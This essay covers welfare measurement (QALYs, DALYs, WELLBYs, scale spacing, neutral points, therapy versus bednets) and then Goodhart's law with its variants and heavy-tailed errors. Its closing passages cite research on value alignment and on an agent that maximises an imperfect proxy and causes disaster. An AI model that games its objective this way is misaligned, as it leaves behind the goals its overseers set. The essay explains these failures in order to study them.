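Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with temperature, which at first could only be ranked and was later measured on a scale. But different kinds of thermometer came to agree, and the rival ways of measuring welfare have no such record. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several besides gambles, most of which depend on an assumption of their own. One method is to find how many years in one state are worth a year in a better one. Health economists use a version of it. Treating the result as an amount of welfare requires assuming that the welfare in a life is the sum of the welfare in its years.

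*True numbers and fake numbers*, a blog essay by cousin_it, bases a general criticism on this lack of agreement. It calls mass a true number because people can measure it in several ways and get the same result, and when two results differ they look for the error. It considers utility fake because theorists prove laws about it but never measure it. One reader objected that utilities do more than rank outcomes, since preferences between gambles also fix the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Another answered that this is true "only among ideal agents, not among apes".

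The discussion then turned to whether reasonable people must obey the axioms. One participant would rather chickens survived than went extinct, but would let any number of them die to avoid any added risk to his grandmother's life. Taken literally, this breaks the continuity axiom, which requires that some risk to her be small enough to accept for the chickens' sake. Another participant replied that his choices could still fit the axioms, because the fate of the chickens would always slightly affect his grandmother's chances. In practice he would then choose for her sake alone, and he probably did not care about chickens. The first participant did not think that breaking the axioms would make him irrational.

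*Pinpointing Utility* gives the best answer to the charge. A single utility means nothing on its own, but a ratio between two differences in utility gives the odds at which a person would accept a gamble, and accepting some odds commits her to accepting others. Suppose someone values a sandwich as much as a 1 in 500 chance of a day as a whale, and also as much as a 30% chance of sun on a rainy day. To be consistent, she must then value certain sunshine as much as a 1 in 150 chance of being a whale for a day. She may not have noticed this, and she can check whether she agrees.

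This answer justifies reading Bob's 0.6 as a statement about gambles, but not as an amount of satisfaction. Even the statement about gambles holds only if his choices are consistent. If he would exchange the library for a 60% chance of the hall, yet prefers a coin toss between the hall and the library to a 90% chance of the hall, no set of utilities matches both choices, and any utilities an analyst assigns him describe someone more consistent than he is.

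## What a welfare score measures, and whether such scores can be added

Decision theorists infer a person's utilities from choices between gambles, but these utilities do not measure how satisfied the person is. Health economists and wellbeing researchers ask people directly to value a state of health or to rate their own lives. They then add the answers across people and years so that a ministry can compare, for example, a cancer drug with a programme for lonely pensioners. Anyone who reads the total as an amount of welfare has to explain what welfare is and why it makes sense to add the answers.

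### Three views of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not this makes them feel better. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them.

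A case adapted from the philosopher Shelly Kagan shows how hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists disagree. A man dies content, believing that his wife loved him and his colleagues respected him. In fact they despised him and were pretending. A hedonist has to accept that the man's life went well, because the deception never made him feel worse. A desire theorist will say it went badly, because he wanted real love and respect and didn't get them. Now suppose he never cared whether the affection was real as long as it felt good. The desire theorist then has no reason to say his life went badly, but an objective list theorist still thinks the man missed something that makes a life better.

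If a survey had asked this man to rate his life from 0 to 10, he might well have answered 9. A few philosophers identify welfare with being satisfied with one's life, and for them the 9 is correct. For other philosophers, whether the 9 overstates his welfare depends on which theory of welfare is true, and a better questionnaire would not settle that.

### QALYs, DALYs and WELLBYs

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One common way to find the weights is the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state, such as moderate pain with moderate anxiety, and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. If a respondent answers 7.5, the state gets a weight of 0.75. A treatment that restores someone from this state to full health for four years then produces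 4 × 0.25 = 1 QALY.

For one widely used set of British weights, interviewers put such questions to 3,395 people. Some respondents considered some states worse than death, and the calculation for those states produced extreme values. Someone who would accept three months in a state only if nine years and nine months of full health followed gave it a weight of −39. A few answers like this would have dominated the average, so the researchers rescaled the negative weights to make the lowest possible one −0.975. They had sensible statistical reasons for doing this, but no evidence that the state was forty times less bad than the respondent's choice implied.

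A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is a lost year of healthy life, so on its scale 0 stands for full health and 1 for death. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the harm done by hundreds of diseases and injuries, described two people to each respondent and asked which was healthier. They inferred the distance between two health states from how evenly the answers split. In the standard statistical model for such data, an 80–20 split implies a gap nearly seven times as wide as a 55–45 split. This assumes that people agree more when the difference is larger, but nearly everyone would say that a person with one sprained finger is healthier than a person with two, even though the difference is slight. The researchers then used questions about preventing deaths and illness to place death on the scale.

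To measure WELLBYs, or wellbeing-adjusted life years, researchers ask people to rate their own lives. A typical question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. One WELLBY is one point on this scale for one person for one year. A programme that raises ten people's answers by half a point for two years therefore produces ten WELLBYs.

| | What respondents judge | Whose life | Closest view of welfare |
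|---|---|---|---|
| QALY | how much time in full health is worth a longer time in worse health | an imagined version of their own | desire view, for health only |
| DALY | which of two people is healthier | strangers' | none, though health is on most objective lists |
| WELLBY | how satisfied they are | their own | life satisfaction |

The match in every row is only approximate. QALY weights come mostly from members of the public imagining an illness, and patients who have it may want something else. Hedonists can use WELLBYs only as a proxy. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effects on wellbeing, is interested in happiness in the hedonist's sense but relies mainly on life satisfaction. Its *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019) gives a practical reason. People answer the satisfaction question in about 30 seconds, whereas reconstructing the previous day hour by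 hour and rating how it felt takes about 40 minutes. The two kinds of answer are correlated, but ratings of feelings change over the week and have no correlation with education, while life satisfaction is the same on Mondays as on Saturdays and is strongly correlated with education.

### Is there an amount of health?

The makers of the DALY wanted to measure health, which is narrower than welfare, and some of them described their weights as "quantifications of the overall health levels" of different states. In *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease*, Hausman (2012) argues that there is no such quantity as overall health. Health has several dimensions, such as mobility, pain and memory, with no common unit. As with regions A and B, the ranking is clear only when one person is better off on all of them. Hausman compares states of health to bundles of goods, where nobody can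 say whether ten apples and a loaf are more than two apples and three loaves.

People can still say which bundle they would rather have, and they can likewise say how good or bad a state of health is. Hausman accepts burden-of-disease figures if they are read as sums of the values that people place on states of health. A health minister can keep using these figures, but she reifies them if she announces that a disease has destroyed a certain quantity of health.

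The philosopher John Broome argued that researchers should stop measuring health and instead measure how disease affects welfare. Asthma is less bad for someone in good housing, and blindness is less bad for someone with access to the internet, so a type of illness has no fixed effect on how well a life goes. Hausman points out that this difficulty affects any way of valuing health states, but he rejects Broome's remedy. Many people who lose the use of their legs adapt, and their welfare recovers although they still cannot walk. If researchers counted only lost welfare, they would have to say either that paraplegia is no great disability for these people or, falsely, that they cannot live excellent lives. Hausman thinks it is a serious disability regardless, because it closes off opportunities. His example is a good reason to keep health and welfare apart. It also means that nobody can convert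 DALYs into welfare at a fixed rate, since the same loss of health can reduce one person's welfare much more than another's.

### What correlations can show

Researchers who use life satisfaction scores defend them mainly by showing that they correlate with other signs of a good life. People with high scores smile more, and their friends rate them as happier. Low scores are associated with more frequent thoughts of suicide, and in a Finnish study they predicted suicide 20 years later. The Happier Lives Institute also notes that people skip the life satisfaction question about as rarely as questions about their education or marital status, which suggests that they find it meaningful.

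In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron argue that checks of this sort do not establish that a scale measures welfare. They accept that a measure gains support when many kinds of evidence fit together, but object that researchers leave out one kind, arguments about what welfare is, and then treat good statistical properties as enough. A correlation with smiling supports a scale of welfare only if there is reason to think that people who smile more have better lives.

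The deceived man smiled often, his friends would have called him happy, and he never thought of suicide. His score of 9 fits every correlation that researchers look for, yet a hedonist and an objective list theorist still disagree about whether his life went well. The correlations do show that people's answers reflect something important about their lives. Someone with independent grounds for hedonism can also treat the answers as evidence about welfare.

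### Choosing against one's own satisfaction

A desire theorist can also test life satisfaction scores by checking whether people choose what they expect to satisfy them. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave survey respondents pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would give them higher wellbeing. In one pair, a job paid $80,000 and left time for a good night's sleep, or paid $140,000 but came with unusual hours and less sleep. The two answers usually agreed, but the differences were systematic. People gave up some expected wellbeing for a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness or social status.

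These choices were hypothetical, so the same economists also studied how medical students ranked the hospitals where they might train, which is one of the most important decisions of a doctor's career. Knowledge at Wharton's *Happiness Isn't Everything* reports that people often knowingly passed up the option that would please them most for something else they valued.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) studied the question on a much larger scale in *What Do People Want?*. They asked 3,358 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, about 126 aspects of life. Respondents first rated how much of each aspect they had, from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes, such as a rise of four points in one aspect or six in another. The economists used more than a million such choices to estimate how much people value one more point of each aspect. A point of life satisfaction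 was worth about twice as much as a point of the average aspect. Points of family wellbeing, financial security and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average, and a point of one's children's health was worth 67 times the average.

These figures are limited because people may overstate how much they care about their children, although ratings of how admirable each aspect sounds explained only 15% of the differences in value. A "point" of children's health may also represent a larger change than a point of satisfaction, but the broad pattern stayed the same when Benjamin and colleagues tried other units.

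If this pattern holds, a government that maximises life satisfaction will not give people what they most want. This is a serious problem for someone who uses WELLBYs to measure satisfied desires. It is less of a problem for a hedonist, who can answer that parents often sacrifice their own welfare for their children, and that a measure of the parents' welfare should record the sacrifice as a loss. The choices show what people want, but they are evidence about welfare only for someone who already thinks that welfare consists in people getting what they want. In *Measuring Self-Reported Well-Being*, Heffetz and Caspi (2025) recommend that researchers collect several such measures and use them alongside traditional outcomes.

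### Equal steps

If a government wants to raise life satisfaction, its analysts have to assume, when they add up the scores, that every step on the scale is the same size and means the same for different people. If some of its programmes save lives, the analysts also need to know which score counts as zero.

Programme A raises one person's score from 8 to 9, and programme B raises another's from 2 to 4, so B produces twice as many WELLBYs. But if welfare rises with the square of the score, the steps get larger towards the top, and A produces more welfare than B (17 units against 12).

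| | Gain in score | Gain in the square of the score | Gain in the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: from 8 to 9 | 1 | 17 | 0.17 |
| B: from 2 to 4 | 2 | 12 | 0.59 |

A now wins by 17 to 12. If welfare rises with the square root of the score instead, B wins by more than before. All three versions rank the four scores in the same order, so we cannot use ordinal data to choose between them.

The steps on a satisfaction scale could represent unequal differences in welfare for two reasons. People might space the numbers unevenly when they report how satisfied they are, or welfare might not rise in proportion to satisfaction even if they report it perfectly. Studies of how people use scales can test only the first possibility.

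Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, gives a reason to expect survey respondents to space the numbers on a scale evenly. Respondents want researchers to understand them, but they cannot agree beforehand on how to use the scale. The economist Thomas Schelling gave students a similar problem, in which two strangers have to meet in New York without having arranged a place or time. The most common answer was Grand Central Station at noon, because each student expected others to think of it. Plant suggests that respondents likewise settle on the obvious reading of a scale, taking 0 and 10 as the lowest and highest levels that people actually reach and spacing the numbers evenly, as on the familiar scales for height and weight.

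This is plausible, and there is some evidence for it. The likelihood that people will leave a job or a home falls roughly in a straight line as their satisfaction with it rises. But unless the urge to leave grows evenly with dissatisfaction, the straight line doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal. A large sample doesn't guarantee equal steps either. Averaging cancels out random differences between people, but if everyone treats the steps near the top of the scale as larger, the average will have the same distortion.

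### Bond and Lang's challenge

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed how much depends on the spacing. Many surveys offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", so researchers have to make assumptions about the underlying happiness, often that it follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose that, on this assumption, country X has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while country Y has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. X appears happier.

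But the answers are only ordinal, and replacing each person's happiness h with e^h keeps people in the same order. For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

e^(μ + σ²/2)

This comes to about 4.5 for X and 6.9 for Y, so Y now appears happier. Y has more people at the very top, and the new scale gives them more weight. Unless two groups have exactly the same spread, some stretching of this kind can reverse their order.

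Comparing the median person in each group avoids this problem, because stretching the scale does not change who that person is. This works for ranking countries but not for WELLBYs, because a WELLBY total depends on everyone's score.

### How unevenly people use the scale

Bond and Lang proved that a reversal is nearly always possible. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, set out to discover how uneven the steps would have to be, and whether people's use of the scale is anywhere near that uneven. They treat the distances between neighbouring answers as shares of the whole scale, so an 11-point scale has ten gaps that add up to 1. Their measure of unevenness is

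C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Squaring the scores, as in the example of programmes A and B, produces gaps of 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.19. Their standard deviation is about 0.057 and the largest possible is 0.3, so C is about 0.19.

Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States in April 2026. Each answered the life satisfaction question and then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. Among the 883 people who passed the checks for attention and understanding, the average C was about 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, about another third had a C below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5.

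People may not know how they use a scale, so the economists tried a check that does not rely on introspection. They asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then to give it in ordinary units. The difference in average height between people who gave neighbouring answers shows the size of each step, and C was about 0.14. For weight, C was higher, at 0.17 and 0.24 in two surveys.

Kaiser and Lepinteur treat values of C between 0.15 and 0.20 as plausible, and squaring falls in this range, so the reversal between A and B is plausible too. It is still not likely, because C measures only how uneven the gaps are, not where the wide ones lie. People seem to differ haphazardly in which steps they stretch, so much of the unevenness should cancel out in a large group.

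### Signs and sizes

Kaiser and Lepinteur then tested how much published research depends on treating the steps between scores as equal. They reproduced 73 papers on reported wellbeing from leading economics journals, containing 28,522 estimates of how factors such as income or marriage are associated with people's scores. For each estimate, they calculated the smallest C that would reverse its sign.

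Respacing the scale can reverse a result only if the thing under study raises some people's scores and lowers others'. Suppose a programme moves one person in ten from 2 to 4 and another one in ten from 9 to 8. The average score rises by 0.1, but if the scale is respaced by squaring each score, the average falls by 0.5. If a programme never reduces the share of people above any point on the scale, no respacing can turn its benefit into a harm.

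About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some respacing, and about 25% under a plausible one. Most of these were for background variables that the original papers did not print. Estimates that a paper's conclusions relied on almost never changed sign under a plausible respacing if they were statistically significant at the 5% level. Their significance was less secure, and about 85% of the results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose it.

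The sizes of effects varied much more. In the nine studies that measured both unemployment and household income, with equal steps, unemployment lowered wellbeing by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, and each unit of the logarithm of income raised it by an average of 0.16. Under plausible respacings, the average ratio of the unemployment effect to the income effect ranged from about 2 to 5. In American survey data on 1.2 million people, if the steps are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With C at 0.20, that amount could range from $186,000 to $312,000.

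Researchers who want to know whether unemployment makes people less satisfied can therefore rely on the usual scoring. A funder choosing between two programmes that both help can rely on it less, because it needs to know which helps more and by how much. Other survey measures have the same problem. In the five leading economics journals, some respacing could reverse the signs of 41% of wellbeing estimates, compared with 58% for survey measures of trust and 56% for attitudes to risk. An economist who dismisses WELLBYs for this reason should be equally wary of much other survey research.

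### Comparing people

Even if everyone spaces the numbers evenly, two people may use them differently. Let a person's real satisfaction be

s = a + b × score

As with Ann's and Bob's utilities, comparing changes removes differences in the starting point *a* but not in the unit *b*. If *b* is 0.5 for Ann and 1.5 for Bob, a two-point rise in score means a gain of 1 for her and 3 for him.

Differences in how people use a rating scale do little harm within a randomised trial, because chance spreads the different kinds of respondent evenly between the treated and control groups. They matter when a funder compares trials from different countries. A treatment may also change how people answer. Someone who learns in therapy to judge herself less harshly might give her life a higher score whether or not she feels better, and randomisation cannot separate a change in scoring from a change in feeling.

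*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) proposes calibration questions, which have the same correct answer for everyone. For example, a researcher might show people the same set of grey circles and ask how dark each one is from 0 to 100. If Bob's ratings are always 20 points above Ann's, or spread over twice the range, the researcher can adjust their other answers accordingly. In a sample of about 3,350 people, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics. Part of any gap in reported wellbeing between two groups could therefore come from how they use the scale.

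Calibration works only if people use the scale the same way when rating their lives as when rating circles. It also doesn't establish whether the best life Ann can imagine would be as good for her as the best life Bob can imagine would be for him. Robbins thought only an ethical principle could settle that kind of question.

### Where zero lies

When a programme only improves the lives of people who would be alive anyway, the position of zero makes no difference. When a programme saves a life, analysts have to count everything above the neutral point, the score at which living another year is neither good nor bad for the person. If someone lives 30 more years at level 5, the gain is

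30 × (5 − neutral point)

This is 150 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, 90 if it is 2 and nothing at all if it is 5.

The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a workshop briefing drafted with the help of AI, includes a table of estimates compiled at the Happier Lives Institute that range from 0.56 to 6.05. Most come from samples of about a hundred people or fewer. The wording of the question seems to account for much of the range. In a British pilot study, people asked when life stops being worth living gave an average of 1.26, while people asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance gave 5.30. The largest study, of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and Britain, produced figures of around 2.4 to 2.5, whereas the British Treasury uses 1.

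The two answers from the pilot study need not conflict, because a person can be more dissatisfied than satisfied and still be glad to be alive. But only one can serve as the zero point when valuing lives saved. With a neutral point of 5.30, saving someone who would live 30 years at level 5 counts as a loss of nine WELLBYs. Few people would accept that a doctor harms such a patient by saving them, which is a good reason to think that the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance is not the zero of welfare.

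### Therapy or bednets

All these assumptions matter in a dispute among people who advise donors. StrongMinds, a charity, provides group therapy for depression, mostly to women in Uganda and Zambia. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent children from dying of malaria. In November 2024 the Happier Lives Institute estimated that StrongMinds produces about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. GiveWell, which has long recommended the bednets, had already objected to an earlier version of the analysis. According to The Unjournal, it doubted the conversion of depression scores into life satisfaction and the assumptions about how long the benefits last. It also suspected that some patients say what they think the researchers want to hear, and that journals publish too many favourable results.

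Better trials could settle most of GiveWell's doubts, but they could not show where the neutral point is. Suppose, using invented figures for the nets, that $5,000 saves one child, who then lives 60 years at an average level of 4.5. At the institute's rate, the same $5,000 buys 200 WELLBYs of therapy.

| Neutral point | WELLBYs from $5,000 of nets | WELLBYs from $5,000 of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 200 |
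| 1 | 210 | 200 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |

The nets score higher than therapy if the neutral point is below about 1.2 and lower if it is above. If GiveWell's doubts justify halving the figure for therapy, the nets score higher in all three rows, and therapy overtakes them only when the neutral point passes about 2.8. The comparison would also change if the steps on the scale were unequal, because therapy moves people a short way along one part of the scale, whereas a saved life counts for the whole distance from the neutral point to 4.5.

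The table also assumes that a child who dies loses the 60 years she would have had. Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus deny that death is bad for the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. If they are right, preventing the child's death produces no WELLBYs for her, wherever the neutral point is set, and the case for the nets depends on the illness and family grief they prevent.

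## Goodhart's law: how optimising separates a proxy from its goal

A donor can use WELLBYs per $1,000 simply to compare two charities. If the donor instead ranks five hundred and gives everything to the top one, the donor is also selecting for a high score, and charities that want the money have a reason to raise theirs. Both pressures can weaken the link between a score and the good it is meant to measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. The law is easiest to understand when there is a definite goal, V, such as a programme's actual benefit, and a proxy for it, U, such as the programme's score. People dispute what V is in the case of welfare, but a proxy can fail even when everyone agrees on the goal.

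### Three versions of the law

In the 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy, because that amount had moved fairly predictably with prices and incomes. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, noticed that these relationships broke down, and worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that any pattern observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control. In a recollection reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he repeats a saying attributed to the governor of the Bank of Canada, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us", and describes his 1975 remark as a "humorous, throwaway line".

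The American social scientist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. These are two separate harms. If a city judges its police by the share of crimes they solve, officers may stop recording hard cases, which makes the figure misleading. They may also stop working on those cases, so the policing itself gets worse.

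The failure Goodhart described can occur without anyone cheating. A regularity that a central bank relies on can break down because the bank's own policy has changed the conditions that produced it. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), Campbell studied how people exploit a metric, while Goodhart noticed that an inference fails when the rules change.

Most people know the law in a third form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this rewording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in 1997. It is easier to remember than Goodhart's original, but it allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart described only a tendency. Taken literally, the popular version is false, because under some conditions people can optimise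 a proxy as hard as they like and still get more of what they want.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) aims to clarify when the law holds by distinguishing four mechanisms, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

### Selecting for luck

The regressional mechanism needs nothing more than an imperfect score. Suppose a funder scores many programmes. Each has a true benefit V, counted from the average programme, and a score

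U = V + X

where X is an error. Let V and X be independent, and let each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of σ_V² or σ_X². To find out what to expect from a programme that scores u, the funder can look for a number k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V with U is σ_V², since the error contributes nothing to it, and the variance of U is σ_V² + σ_X². The covariance of V − kU with U is therefore σ_V² − k(σ_V² + σ_X²), which is zero when

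k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

When quantities follow a joint bell curve and are uncorrelated, they are also independent. Knowing the score therefore tells the funder nothing about V − kU, which has an average of 0, and so

E(V | U = u) = ku

If benefits and errors have equal variances, k is one half, and the funder should expect a programme that scores 3 to deliver 1.5. On average, the other half of its score is luck. The shortfall appears because the funder looked at the top of the list, where lucky programmes are more common. It appears even though nobody has cheated and the scores are unbiased across all programmes. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

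The programme with the highest score can still be the best choice, even if its score overstates its expected benefit. If k is one half for both programmes, one that scores 3 has an expected benefit of 1.5, and one that scores 2 has an expected benefit of 1. The order can change if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the score of 3 comes from a small trial whose errors have four times the variance of the true benefits. Then k is one fifth, and the expected benefit is only 0.6. If the programme that scored 2 had a better trial, with k still at one half, a funder who simply takes the highest score will choose the worse programme.

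### Errors with heavy tails

Under the bell curve, a higher score always means a higher expected benefit, but this depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose a programme scores 6, either through a benefit of 3 and an error of 3, or through a benefit of 0 and an error of 6. If V and X follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the first combination is about 8,000 times as likely as the second. The blog essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* compares this with a distribution in which extreme values become rare much more slowly, in proportion to e^(−√|x|). Under that distribution, the second combination is nearly three times as likely as the first.

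A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors have heavier tails than benefits, a very high score usually results from one enormous error. In an invented example, the funder always picks the top scorer. Benefits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores are exactly right, except that one in a thousand contains a clerical slip that adds a random amount between 100 and 1,000.

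| Programmes compared | Chance that no score contains a slip | Expected benefit of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | about 0 |

Comparing a hundred programmes works better than comparing ten. But a funder who compares ten thousand almost certainly picks a programme with a slip, and that programme is no better than average. The winning score gets higher all the way down the table. (These slips have an upper limit, so they only imitate a heavy tail, but over any realistic search the effect is the same.)

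Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the whole gain disappears in the limit if three conditions hold:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which means roughly that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them accounts for nearly all of it.
- High values of V are sufficiently rarer than high values of X. Precisely, for some p > 1, the ratio P(V > t) / P(X > t) still goes to zero when multiplied by t^p.

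As the funder raises the threshold t, the average benefit of the programmes that score above it then approaches the average of all programmes, including those the funder rejected. If X has tails lighter than an exponential curve, as the bell curve does, and V has no upper limit, the average benefit of the accepted programmes instead grows without limit.

One reader of the blog essay objected that "catastrophic" is a strange name for ending up where one began. The objection is fair for a funder choosing among ordinary programmes. The funder has wasted its search, but as long as benefits and errors are independent, the expected benefit of the programme it picks is no lower than average.

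Selecting strongly for U can fail to raise V even when the two are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied goals with an upper limit and errors that follow a very heavy-tailed power law. As selection for U became stricter, V rose at first, then fell sharply back to its unselected average. They derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be in such cases. With a correlation of 0.99, accepting fewer than about the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

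### Leaving the familiar range, and changing it

In the regressional case, the relationship between score and benefit is the same everywhere. The extremal mechanism operates when people optimise U so far that they leave the range in which they learned how U relates to the benefit. Near the ground, for example, wind gets stronger with height, so an engineer who wants to fly a turbine from a kite could use altitude as a proxy for wind speed. Above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the air, wind and height are related differently, so an engineer who flies the kite as high as possible is relying on a rule that applies only lower down. More readings from near the ground would make the engineer more confident without revealing the problem. In other cases, a single rule holds across the whole range, but people have observed too little of the range to tell a gentle curve from a straight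 line.

In the causal mechanism, acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. Suppose a planner measures the wind across a valley and puts windmills where the readings are highest. Each windmill takes energy out of the wind, so if the planner builds enough of them, the wind drops and the old readings no longer predict how much power a windmill will produce. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen even to someone who understands the system perfectly. In a cruder form of the same mistake, a teacher raises pupils' marks by altering them, which changes the proxy, U, but not the goal, V.

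The adversarial mechanism involves other people gaming the proxy. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras to reduce the number of live ones. Some residents bred cobras to kill for the money, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Dead cobras had been a reasonable proxy for progress while people could get them only by hunting, but the reward gave people a reason to breed them. Campbell's law also describes this mechanism, and another example is the law schools that moved weaker students into part-time courses that the rankings left out.

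### Effort that nobody measures

People can also respond to an incentive without trickery, by doing more of what it rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why most employees receive a fixed wage when economic theory at the time implied that employers should reward performance wherever they could measure it. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and that a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. They used the American debate about paying teachers by test results as an example. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

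Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between tested and untested skills, and the benefit to pupils is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. The test is accurate, so the score rises in step with the hours spent on tested skills.

| Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

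Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and do not mind how they divide it. A teacher on a fixed wage will therefore split the hours evenly if the head teacher asks. Once the head pays a bonus for test scores, however small, each hour moved to tested skills raises the teacher's pay and takes no extra effort. The teacher then spends all ten hours on tested skills, which doubles scores but reduces the benefit from 5 to 0. A larger bonus might persuade the teacher to work twenty hours, but the benefit would still be the square root of 20 times 0, which is 0.

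In the model, if the measured task is worthless without the unmeasured one, the best contract pays a fixed wage. A more accurate test would not change this, because it would still leave out the unmeasured task. More generally, the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for time.

The collapse is complete only if the teacher regards all hours as interchangeable and does not care how well the pupils learn. A teacher who does care would stop short of 10 and 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a bonus is more attractive if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach harder ones. They suggest dividing the work so that one teacher does the easily measured tasks, with a bonus, and another does the rest on a fixed wage.

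Their theory fits some of what firms do. They cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein, who found that American electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents on commission, when it was hard to measure what each person sold. The same model explains why contracts for home remodelling rarely include bonuses for finishing on time, even though delays are common and a late finish is easy to observe. A builder rushing to earn the bonus could save time by being less careful and courteous, and the homeowner cannot write care and courtesy into a contract.

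### When optimising a proxy does no harm

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes by what happens among the top scorers as people select for higher and higher values of U.

| Form of the law | Correlation of U with V among top scorers | Average V among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| None | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
| Benign | fades to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below its maximum |
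| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

In the bell-curve example, choosing programmes by their scores does little harm. Among programmes with extremely high scores, the score is a poor guide to which is best, but all of them are likely to be very good. Similarly, tall people are on average better at basketball, though the best professionals are seldom the tallest. A club that recruited by height alone would miss the best player but still do better than one that recruited at random.

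Some errors in a proxy do not affect which option an optimiser chooses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks the options exactly as the goal does, so maximising the proxy also maximises the goal. The same is true of any proxy that always rises with the goal.

An error that depends on the goal can be harmless or worse than useless. If V and X follow a joint bell curve with covariance c, the expected benefit of a programme that scores u is

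E(V | U = u) = u (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c)

When V varies more than X, this fraction is positive whatever the covariance, so selecting for U always helps. Otherwise it can be negative, even without heavy tails. Suppose V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, so that worse programmes tend to get more flattering errors. The fraction is then −0.25, and the funder should expect a programme that scores 4 to have a V of −1, which means it does harm.

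Heavy tails can help the funder if they belong to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal V and the error X both follow power laws and V has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches 1. If a few programmes are a thousand times better than the typical one, and errors that large are much rarer, a very high score is good evidence that a programme is exceptionally good.

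Stopping early also helps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' law. In its model, an agent able to search a vast range of outcomes causes a disaster if it maximises a proxy that contains only modest information about the goal. If the agent's abilities are limited enough, however, maximising some proxy with no more information than that leaves people better off than they are now.

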